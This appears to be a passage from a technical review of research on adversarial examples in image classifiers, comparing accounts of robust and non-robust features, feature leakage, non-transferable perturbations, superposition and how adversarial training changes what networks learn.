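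They then repeated the construction with an adversarially trained network. Accuracy on the original test set fell to 25.2% for the random-label set and 5.8% for the fixed-label set, while agreement with the shifted labels rose to 65.5%. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the new model learned the shifted labels from robust features. The model did learn little that was useful from the robust network's perturbations. But if those perturbations left the cat's own non-robust features in place, those features were also paired with the label "deer", just as the visible cat was. The 65.5% therefore doesn't show which kind of feature the new model used.

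The main result has held up. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt both CIFAR-10 sets in 2026 and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. The second figure is ten points below the original but still more than three times chance.

### Robust features can leak into the random-label set

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested another explanation for the random-label result. The attack might also add faint traces of robust features to the images, and the new model might learn from those.

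To test this, Goh took ten linear features, one for each class, from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Because the features are linear, Goh could certify their robustness exactly for an L2 radius of 0.25. A linear classifier using only these features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-label set and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-label set.

Goh describes the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%" and the second as 6.81% out of 44%. The 44% is the CIFAR-10 result for the fixed-label set, but the CIFAR-10 result for the random-label set is 63.3%. The 88% seems to come from the neighbouring column of the table, which gives 87.9% for restricted ImageNet. Goh trained and tested on CIFAR-10, so the 23.5% should be compared with 63.3%. Robust linear features alone therefore reach 37% of the full accuracy, not 27%. The share is about a quarter if we subtract the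 10% expected from guessing from both accuracies. Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound on the leak, because non-linear robust features might leak more.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the point and say it was one of their reasons for building the fixed-label set. Their example is a feature that equals $1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, with an attack budget of 0.1. When the new labels are random, the feature has zero correlation with them. Attacking each image towards its new label shifts the feature by 0.1 in that direction, which raises the correlation to 0.1. A model can then learn the feature from the attacked images, even though the feature is robust and the attack is far too small to flip its sign.

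The example extends easily to the fixed-label set. With two classes, the new label is always $t = -y$. A feature with mean $\mu y$ on clean images has mean

$$\mu y + \epsilon t = (\epsilon - \mu)\,t$$

after the attack. For the cat-and-dog feature this is $-0.9t$, so a model that learns the feature from the fixed-label set learns it backwards and fails on clean images. For a fragile feature with $\mu = 0.05$ it is $+0.05t$, and the model learns the correct association. In this simple setting, a feature can help on the original test set only if $\mu < \epsilon$, which is the condition for the attack to reverse it. Success on the fixed-label set is therefore evidence of reversal, whereas the random-label set shows only that the attack moved some predictive feature towards the target.

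Goh's 6.81% fits this account. It is below chance, as one would expect if the robust features still pointed to the original class. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy on the fixed-label set. (The certificate covers only half of the 0.5 budget that Ilyas and colleagues used, so it does not by itself rule out that the attack reversed some of the ten features.)

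The distinction matters for later work that uses random targets. In 2026, Mouton and colleagues built relabelled sets of this type from five collections of medical images, using 100 PGD steps and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They scored models by balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally. On tissue slides, where chance is 11%, a model trained on the relabelled set reached 59.24%, compared with 88.55% for a model with ordinary training. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%, a model trained on the relabelled set reached 81.62%.

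Mouton and colleagues attribute the success of the relabelled models to non-robust features alone. Goh's result shows that this claim is too strong for a set with random labels and several classes, although leakage on the scale that Goh measured would not explain a score as high as 59%. The models certainly learned fragile features. Their accuracy was at most 0.04% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and their accuracy on most of the collections fell close to chance when blur, noise or compression altered the test images.

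### Perturbations that fool one model and teach nothing

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which may contain predictive patterns whether or not the attack needs them to succeed. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives the example of perturbing an image of a dog so that a model classifies it as a plane. Planes usually appear against the sky, so following the gradient may make the image bluer. A new model could learn from the added blue, even though the attack might have worked just as well without it.

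Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool a network $f$ without such patterns. The method uses ten other networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, which have the same architecture and training data as $f$ but different random starting weights. The attack then minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct class $y$. If different networks learn the same predictive patterns, a perturbation that changes only $f$'s prediction must exploit something specific to $f$.

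Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for the L-infinity attacks and 2.5 for the L2 attacks. Every attack fooled $f$ at least 98.6% of the time. For each attack, Nakkiran then measured how often the same images fooled a newly trained network into the same wrong class, and trained another new model on a fixed-label set made from that attack.

| Attack | Success on a fresh network | Trained model, true labels | Trained model, shifted labels |
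|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost never transfer to another network, and a model trained on the perturbed images learns the same shifted labels that a person would learn from them. These perturbations are adversarial bugs, as Crawford and colleagues later defined the term.

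The method's second term complicates this reading because it strengthens patterns of the original class as well as keeping predictive patterns of the target class out of the image. In a fixed-label set, stronger cat patterns with the label "deer" make the wrong rule easier to learn, which could mask a weak useful signal. Random labels avoid this problem because the original class then has no consistent relation to the new label. Crawford and colleagues' models scored 7.8% with fixed labels and 11.3%, barely above chance, with random ones, so these perturbations do seem to contain almost nothing that a new model can use.

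Crawford and colleagues also checked whether the two kinds of adversarial example still fool their network after the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes it had seen in training. After these changes, the network still assigned 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples to the target class, but it assigned 85.7% of the non-transferable examples to their original class. A pattern that really predicts a class should survive a small crop or rotation, as most PGD perturbations did.

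Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis requires only that some do, because a model with every flaw fixed would then still be vulnerable. They also think Nakkiran's result supports a link between transfer and features. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the set. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they transfer least and models learn least from them.

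Engstrom and colleagues are less convincing in another part of the reply, where they argue that if PGD merely leaked a few non-robust features, a model trained on the fixed-label set would mostly learn the visible content. Their own model relied more on the perturbations. Nakkiran's model for the L-infinity PGD attack did the opposite, predicting the shifted labels more often than the true ones (40.4% to 23.7%). Which of the two a model relies on more therefore depends on details such as the norm, the budget, the number of steps and the architecture. Accuracy well above chance on the true labels is the more consistent finding, since it appears with both of Nakkiran's PGD attacks and in the replication by Crawford and colleagues.

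Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, perturbations of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. A successful attack, even with PGD, therefore does not prove that a non-robust feature exists.

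### Useful for which kind of learning?

All these experiments judge a feature by how well it helps a model predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, consider this too narrow because a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted on every training image of one class, also predicts the label. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help when a model learns in other ways.

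Li and colleagues compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three kinds of self-supervised learning, which train a network on images without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion modelling, it removes added noise. They fit a linear classifier to each network's representation to measure what the network had learned.

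Their non-robust training set is related to the two relabelled sets but uses another procedure by Ilyas and colleagues. They start from an unrelated image and perturb it, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network's representation of it is close to that of a chosen target image. They then give it the target image's label. They also build a robust counterpart with an adversarially trained network. For each of four learning methods, they divide the accuracy from the altered images by the accuracy from natural ones, and report the worst ratio.

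On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, non-robust features kept 0.645 of the natural accuracy in supervised learning but only 0.141 in diffusion modelling. Non-robust features that Li and colleagues extracted from a contrastive network showed the reverse mismatch, with 60.02% accuracy in contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 but 18.71% in supervised learning.

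Attacks transferred poorly between methods as well. A classifier built on a contrastive network had 78.51% accuracy on clean images. An attack on the contrastive loss reduced this to 70.31%, while an attack of the same size on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%. But a simpler attack, which only pushed the network's representation away from the clean image's, reduced accuracy to 33.20%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the divide between methods is not absolute.

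They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of learning. Their own supervised networks learned from perturbations, which is consistent with the finding that perturbations contain patterns that predict labels. But the conclusion narrows "useful" to mean useful for supervised learning. Training without labels does little to make a network pick out a faint pattern laid over an unrelated picture, so a low score partly reflects the training objective. The narrower meaning is the relevant one for most adversarial training, which is supervised.

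### Why perturbations carry the training data with them

Eric Wallace, another participant in the 2019 exchange, compared the experiments to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new model copies features from the old one, as they had proposed, and that the copying could help on real test images only if those features were predictive there. The copying cannot be a transfer of the old model's weights, because new models with different architectures learn from the same perturbations.

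A linear model shows how the copying can work. Take $N$ images with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, and let the first classifier use the weights

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i,$$

which is the direction of a first gradient step from zero. An L2 attack towards a random label $t_i$ adds $\epsilon t_i w/\|w\|$ to each image. Every perturbation is thus a miniature summary of the whole training set, with each image counted for or against according to its true label. If a second classifier learns in the same way from the attacked images and the random labels, its weights are

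$$w' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i x_i + \epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The original images have random signs in the first term and largely cancel, while the perturbations in the second term all add up in the direction of $w$. With 50,000 images of typical length 14 and a perturbation budget of 0.5, the first term has a length of about 0.06 and the second has a length of 0.5. The second classifier therefore ends up close to the first, even though it was trained without true labels.

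In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) analyse a network with one hidden layer, assuming that the training images are mutually orthogonal. They prove that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise. Under mild conditions, the new network's decision boundary matches that of a network trained on clean data, except in certain regions.

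Real images are not orthogonal, and Kumano and colleagues drop this assumption in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024). If the network is wide enough, the result holds for any data distribution, and a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled images. The proof still assumes two classes, random labels and a fixed last layer. Deep networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples do much worse than those trained on clean images, with 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 95.3%. Still, the proofs make it unlikely that learning from perturbations is specific to one dataset or architecture.

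### Attacked images with correct labels

The experiments with relabelled images show that when PGD attacks a standard network, it reverses some of the image's non-robust features so that they indicate the target class. It can also add faint traces of that class's robust features. It slightly weakens the image's own robust features but does not remove them.

Adversarial training uses such images with their correct labels, and Nakkiran shows what would happen if the images stayed the same throughout training. Moving every label in the fixed-label set back by one class gives each attacked cat the correct label "cat", but the image still contains non-robust features of a deer. The model trained on the original labels gave the true class for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Renaming the classes cannot affect how a network learns, so a model trained on the shifted labels would give the class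 before the true one for the same 43.7%. It would label cats as birds and dogs as deer, even though its training images looked normal and had correct labels.

This result is the deep-network version of what happened with the refitted linear classifier, which learned to use the reversed features with the opposite sign. Training on a fixed set of PGD images therefore cannot make a network ignore non-robust features, because they still predict the labels in those images. If adversarial training does reduce a network's reliance on non-robust features, the reduction must depend on the attack changing as the network learns.

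## How does training on attacked inputs weaken non-robust features inside a network?

Adversarial training generates new attacks at every step, so a fragile pattern increases the loss as soon as the network relies on it. In a linear model, this drives the pattern's weight to zero. In a network with hidden layers, training can instead alter a small part of each neuron, stop a neuron from growing, or prevent the network from encoding the pattern at all. Researchers have studied these changes in simplified models where they know every feature in advance.

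### Small impurities in every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, build each input from a dictionary of $d$ perpendicular directions $M_1, \dots, M_d$, all of length 1:

$$x = \sum_j z_j M_j + \xi.$$

Only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are nonzero in any one input, and those typically have size $1/\sqrt{k}$. The term $\xi$ is noise. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^*_j z_j$. The $w^*_j$ all have similar magnitudes, so every direction matters about equally.

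The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. A neuron with weights $M_j$ and a suitable threshold responds to direction $j$ and outputs zero for weaker signals. A network with one such neuron per direction would be accurate and robust, whereas no linear classifier is robust on these data.

Ordinary training comes close to this solution. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, up to constant factors, many neurons end up with the weights

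$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \ne j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}.$$

The sum is a "dense mixture" containing a faint trace of every other direction. It builds up because gradient descent adds whatever correlates with the label on average, and the combined direction $\sum_j w^*_j M_j$ always does. Clean inputs barely activate the mixture, so training on them does not remove it. The result holds even with unlimited data, so overfitting is not the cause.

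Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 28$, with no noise and every constant set to 1. A typical clean score is the sum of 28 terms of size 0.19 with mixed signs, so its size is about 1. The mixtures change that score by less than 0.1. An attacker then adds a perturbation of length 0.19, spread evenly over all 10,000 directions and aimed against the label. Through the mixtures, it shifts every active neuron the same way by about 0.05, and the 28 shifts add up to about 1.5, which is enough to flip a typical label. Without the mixtures, the same perturbation would move the score by only 0.05.

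Adversarial training removes the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li start from the normally trained network and train it on inputs attacked with the fast gradient method, which generalizes FGSM to any norm. For an L2 budget slightly below $1/\sqrt{k}$, they prove that the resulting network withstands every allowed perturbation on almost all inputs, although the training attack takes only one step. The weights change very little, since the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the weights approaches zero as $d$ grows.

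Allen-Zhu and Li therefore write that adversarial training does not "remove existing, non-robust features". They use "feature" to mean a neuron's whole weight vector, and the neurons survive training. But the combined direction is a useful, non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term, because it correlates with the label and a small perturbation reverses that correlation. The network stops relying on this direction, so the disagreement is mostly about the definition of "feature".

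The guarantee against every perturbation also requires a strong training attack. With a weaker attack, the theorem guarantees only that the network withstands that attack, and Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the network can do so without losing the whole mixture. Even in this simple model, then, a network can be highly accurate under the training attack and still rely somewhat on the fragile direction.

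### Non-robust features that stop growing

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li model data as having separate robust and non-robust features. Each image is a set of patches, and each class has one robust direction $u$ and one non-robust direction $v$. A few patches contain $u$ (a cat's ears, for example) at a strength $\alpha$ well above the perturbation budget. Many more contain $v$ (faint fur texture, for example) at a strength $\beta$ that a perturbation within the budget can cancel.

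The network is a two-layer convolutional network whose activation is zero for negative inputs and cubic for small positive ones. If $A$ is a filter's weight on $u$ and $B$ its weight on $v$, then early in standard training

$$\text{growth of } A \propto A^2 \sum \alpha^3, \qquad \text{growth of } B \propto B^2 \sum \beta^3,$$

where the sums run over the patches that contain each feature. In a simulation, Li and Li used one robust patch with $\alpha = 2$ and fifteen non-robust patches with $\beta = 1$, so the sums are 8 and 15. Growth feeds on itself, which magnifies this difference. If both weights start equal, these equations imply that $B$ shoots up when $A$ has only about doubled. The network then classifies its training images correctly, the gradient fades, and $A$ stays small. Li and Li prove that standard training ends this way, with near-perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust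 accuracy.

Adversarial training changes the growth rates. The attack in the proof takes one gradient step and clips the result to the budget $\epsilon$. For a feature of strength $s$, this multiplies its growth by roughly

$$\Big(1 - \min\big\{\epsilon/s,\; \tilde\eta R\big\}\Big)^3,$$

where $\tilde\eta$ is the attack's step size and $R$ is the sum of the cubed weights on that feature across the filters. The expression in the large brackets is the fraction of the feature that survives the attack. Because the attack follows the gradient, it is weak while the network hardly uses the feature and grows stronger as the network comes to rely on it.

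The simulation used $\epsilon = 1.2$, which lets the attack remove at most 60% of the robust feature. That feature therefore keeps growing at 6.4% or more of its normal rate. The attack can cancel the non-robust feature completely, and that feature stops growing once $\tilde\eta R$ reaches about 1. A filter that detects $v$ then gets no gradient from the attacked patch, because its activation is flat at zero and below.

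The network therefore learns mostly non-robust features at first, and robust features overtake them later. In the simulation, this happened at about epoch 150 of 1,000. Until then, clean accuracy was perfect and accuracy under PGD was zero.

The proof requires only that the weight on $u$ become much larger than the weight on $v$, so the weight on $v$ need not return to zero. Reliance on the non-robust feature becomes relatively small but need not disappear. Li and Li leave training with multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

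### More features than dimensions

Another line of research looks at how a layer stores its features. If each feature is a direction in the layer's activations, a layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network packs in more features by letting their directions overlap. Reading out feature $j$ then gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j),$$

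where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can nudge many of them together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that a small network became more vulnerable as it packed in more features per dimension, though they hesitated to extend the claim to practice. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best L2 perturbation for a linear classifier with a narrow middle layer. PGD's perturbations pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Some agreement is inevitable, because in a linear network that direction is exactly the gradient of the margin between two classes.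 Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

On this account, the weakness comes from how the network stores features, not from the data. In the linear task, Stevinson and colleagues recompute the true class after each attack and count only attacks that leave it unchanged. If adversarial training reduces interference, it can make a network more robust without removing any fragile pattern that predicts the label.

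*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis used the toy network that Elimadi later reused, with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained it on an equal mix of clean inputs and inputs altered by a one-step L2 attack, limited to 10% of the input's length. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and in the networks they compared directly, average interference was about half that of the standard network. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so how the features overlap seems to matter too.

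The measure of features per dimension adds up squared weights, so it can fall because a network drops some features or because it shrinks all of them. Elimadi counted the dropped features directly. Of the 100 features, 30 were labelled "robust" in advance and had their values multiplied by 6.0, while 70 were labelled "non-robust" and had theirs multiplied by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90), the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

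### How much the 70 dropped features prove

The scaling makes this result much less surprising. At a sparsity of 0.90, an active robust feature has a value of about 5.7 and an active non-robust one about 0.19, while the attack budget is about 0.94. An attack that uses its whole budget on one feature the network reconstructs adds a squared error of about 0.9. Leaving out a non-robust feature adds at most 0.04 on any input, compared with about 32 for an active robust one. The network therefore has less error under attack if it drops the weak features, and any cut-off between the two groups would select exactly 70.

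This calculation supports Elimadi's explanation that fragile features inflate the loss under attack. But the scaling also affects how much each feature matters. Because the loss squares the errors, a robust feature counts 900 times as much as a non-robust one, and omitting all 70 non-robust features adds only about 8% as much loss as omitting a single robust one. The experiment therefore can't show whether non-robust features are weakened because they are fragile or because they contribute little to the loss. A fairer test would weight the loss so that omitting any feature increased it by the same amount.

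Classification differs from reconstruction in what makes a feature useful. In Li and Li's model of classification, weak features are numerous enough to dominate standard training, and dropping them gives up their contribution to lowering the loss. A reconstruction task has no labels, so a feature is "useful" there only in the sense that the network must reproduce its value.

Elimadi's other experiments raise further doubts. With 100 statistically identical features, adversarial training still dropped more features than standard training, so the effect does not require a separate group of fragile features. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently dropped more features at those levels. Elimadi reports that dropped features have more interference, but measures this after rescaling the weights. A dropped feature has almost no weight by definition,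 so its direction after rescaling may be mostly noise.

Elimadi uses a single-step attack, as Gorton and Lewis do. The experiment shows that adversarial training can erase weak features from a hidden layer, in a setting where erasing them has almost no downside.

### Training can discard robust features too

Adversarial training seems to remove more than non-robust features, since robustness on test images tends to decline late in training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute this decline, called robust overfitting, to the loss of cross-class features, which several classes share. For instance, wheels help to identify both cars and trucks.

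To measure reliance on such features, they multiply each activation in the network's last hidden layer by its weight for the correct class. They average these contributions over each class's attacked test images, compute the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes, and add up the positive similarities. A high total means the network uses similar features for different classes.

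For a network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at epoch 108, when accuracy under attack peaked at 47.8%. By epoch 200, the total had dropped to 9.0 and accuracy under attack to 42.5%. At a budget of 2/255, the network changed little between its best and last epochs.

Wei and colleagues explain this with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when present, and the loss is the score of the strongest rival class minus the score of the correct class. Working through their objective gives optimal weights proportional to

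$$\mu - 2\epsilon \quad \text{(own feature)}, \qquad \max\Big\{0,\; \mu - 2\epsilon - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big\} \quad \text{(shared feature)}.$$

The attack reduces the margin by $2\epsilon$ because it lowers the correct class's features and raises the rival's. Shared features add a further penalty because each one separates the correct class from only one of its rivals. The strongest rival lacks the weaker of the correct class's two shared features, and the weaker of two noisy values is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ below the mean.

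With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, training drops the shared features at any budget above about 0.36 but keeps each class's own feature at budgets up to 0.5. At a budget of 0.4, an attack can lower a shared feature's average only from 1 to 0.6, so the feature is robust, but training still discards it. Wei and colleagues prove that giving it weight, up to the weight of the class's own feature, would make correct classification under attack more likely. The loss rewards a large average margin, which does not guarantee few errors.

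The theorem illustrates the mechanism but does not establish it for real networks, because they use cross-entropy. Soft labels, which give some probability to similar classes, provide further evidence. When Wei and colleagues took soft labels from a second network, the similarity between classes barely fell late in training. This fits their account, though soft labels also change training in other ways. It also fits the explanation in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* that the network memorises non-robust features from the attacked images. A network could lose robust features and gain non-robust ones at the same time, so a drop in accuracy under attack could come from either change or both.

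### Tests in real networks

In the purification, stalled growth and superposition accounts, standard training leaves a network sensitive to certain directions because clean data don't penalize that sensitivity, whereas attacks on the current network do. The accounts differ on what remains after adversarial training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's purification model, the neurons remain with small corrections. In Li and Li's stalled growth model, non-robust weights remain but matter less, and in Elimadi's superposition model, fragile features disappear from the hidden layer entirely.

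Allen-Zhu and Li looked for small corrections to neurons in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. They froze the early layers of an adversarially trained network, gave the later layers new random weights, and trained those layers first on clean images and then on attacked ones. Neurons in the layer they examined kept largely the same direction after the switch to attacked images, while robust accuracy, measured with one L2 attack, rose from 0% to over 42%. But they stopped the last stage once accuracy matched that of the original robust network, because longer training might change individual neurons too much. The experiment shows that small changes can be enough to produce this robustness, but it does not show whether adversarial training normally stops there.

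Li and Li tested their prediction on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they made non-robust versions of the data by rebuilding images from a standard network's representations, and robust versions by using an adversarially trained network's. During standard training, new networks improved mainly on the non-robust versions. Adversarial training limited that improvement and raised accuracy on the robust versions. These results fit the theory, but they depend on how cleanly the rebuilt images separate the two kinds of feature, and Crawford and colleagues dispute that similar datasets separate them cleanly.

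The evidence on superposition from real networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. We would expect this if PGD exploits interference more effectively than FGSM, but an autoencoder might also use more directions because the activations are unfamiliar.

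Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) that adversarial training with PGD can also increase the number of features. They counted "effective features" by how evenly a layer's activity is spread over an autoencoder's directions, so that ten equally active directions count as ten. The count rose to as much as twice its original value on simple two-class tasks, but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. It tended to rise in wider networks and fall in narrower ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in early layers and rose to as much as four times its original value in deep layers.

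These results may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training tends towards fewer features on harder tasks. But neither experiment shows which features a network gained or lost. A deep layer could gain enough robust features to raise its count whether it kept its non-robust features or lost them all. Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder jointly on a standard and an adversarially trained network, which would let researchers compare the two networks' features directly.

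## How much do adversarially trained networks still rely on non-robust features?

Adversarial training makes the features a network uses harder to manipulate, but a large enough perturbation still manipulates them. Crawford and colleagues estimate that on CIFAR-10, overturning the features of an adversarially trained network takes about four times as large a change to the pixels as overturning those of a standard network. Researchers make such estimates indirectly, by rebuilding images so that they contain only what a particular network responds to, or by checking whether a perturbation made for one network also changes the output of similar networks.

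### Rebuilding the training set from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues made a "robustified" version of the CIFAR-10 training set with a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 0.5. They treat the activations in the network's penultimate layer, which feed its final linear classifier, as the features it uses. Let $g(x)$ be these activations for a training image $x$. The procedure takes a second training image at random and changes its pixels by gradient descent to solve

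$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The rebuilt image $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. On CIFAR-10 the search takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1 and has no perturbation budget, so the image can change visibly. If $x$ shows a horse and the search starts from an image of a ship, the robust network responds to the rebuilt image much as it does to the horse.

The random start is meant to make all other features useless. The ship's fragile patterns may remain in the picture, but because starting images are unrelated to the labels, these patterns do not predict the labels across the whole dataset. This works only if the search does not change the features that the robust network ignores, an assumption Ilyas and colleagues state.

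They then trained new networks in the standard way on the rebuilt images and tested them on the ordinary test set. As a control, they also rebuilt the training set with a standard network.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Under attack, L2 0.25 | Under attack, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, rebuilt with a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
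| Standard, rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

A network trained without adversarial examples kept 48.20% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.25. Ilyas and colleagues also tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different attack loss, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. New networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the training images were not simply encoding the weights of the original ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that they had filtered non-robust features out of the data, and that the data are therefore a source of adversarial vulnerability.

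The filtered data still produced a much less robust network than adversarial training did. To examine this gap, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the new network with a budget of 0.25. Its accuracy was 77.33% on its rebuilt training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Part of the drop therefore comes from imperfect generalisation, and part from the difference between rebuilt and natural images.

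Li and colleagues repeated the construction in 2023 and tested it with AutoAttack. At the same L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on such data had 18.93% accuracy, not far from the original 21.85%. For an L-infinity budget of 4/255, they report 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. When they trained networks on robustified data with other learning methods, such as contrastive learning, accuracy under AutoAttack fell as low as 0.23%. They concluded that robust features alone cannot make a network robust and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model. (They also found that the choice of data augmentation, the random crops and flips applied during training, changes the robustness a lot, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.)

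The conclusion assumes that the rebuilt images contain only robust features. If they still contained non-robust features, those would be enough to explain the gap.

### Testing a perturbation on networks from other seeds

To separate these explanations, Crawford and colleagues needed a way to tell when an attack has manipulated a feature of the data. They reason that a perturbation that changes a predictive pattern should affect every network that has learned the pattern, whereas one that exploits a flaw in one network's weights should affect only that network.

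For each network they attack, they train four more with the same architecture, data and training procedure but different random seeds. They average the class probabilities that these four networks give for the clean image $x$, written $\tilde f(x)$, and do the same for the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$. The score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho},$$

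where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved. If an attack turns a cat into a "deer" and the score is about 1, the other four networks see the attacked image as differently from the original as they would see a real deer. If the score is about 0, they hardly notice the attack, and Crawford and colleagues count it as an adversarial bug.

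There is no natural cut-off between the two, so they report the share of successful attacks that score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Even 0.10 is a low threshold. If $JS$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the word "distance" usually implies, an attack can reach it by raising the average probability of the wrong class from 1% to 5%. A score above 0.10 therefore shows that an attack influenced the other networks, but doesn't show that it fooled them.

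The table gives their results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The attack is targeted PGD with 100 steps and an L-infinity budget. For adversarial training, they used seven PGD steps with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Score below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
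| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

For both networks, bugs account for a large share of successful attacks at small budgets and almost none at large ones. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting bugs often takes a smaller perturbation than manipulating features, and that PGD tends to manipulate features when the budget is large enough.

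They also write that adversarial training protects against bugs, and the table is consistent with this. If we take the drop from clean accuracy (94.1% for the standard network and 87.8% for the adversarially trained one) as the attack success rate, then at 5/255 bugs fool the standard network on about 13% of test images and the adversarially trained one on about 4%. Bugs account for a larger share of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network (42.8%, compared with 14.5% on the standard one), but far fewer attacks on it succeed.

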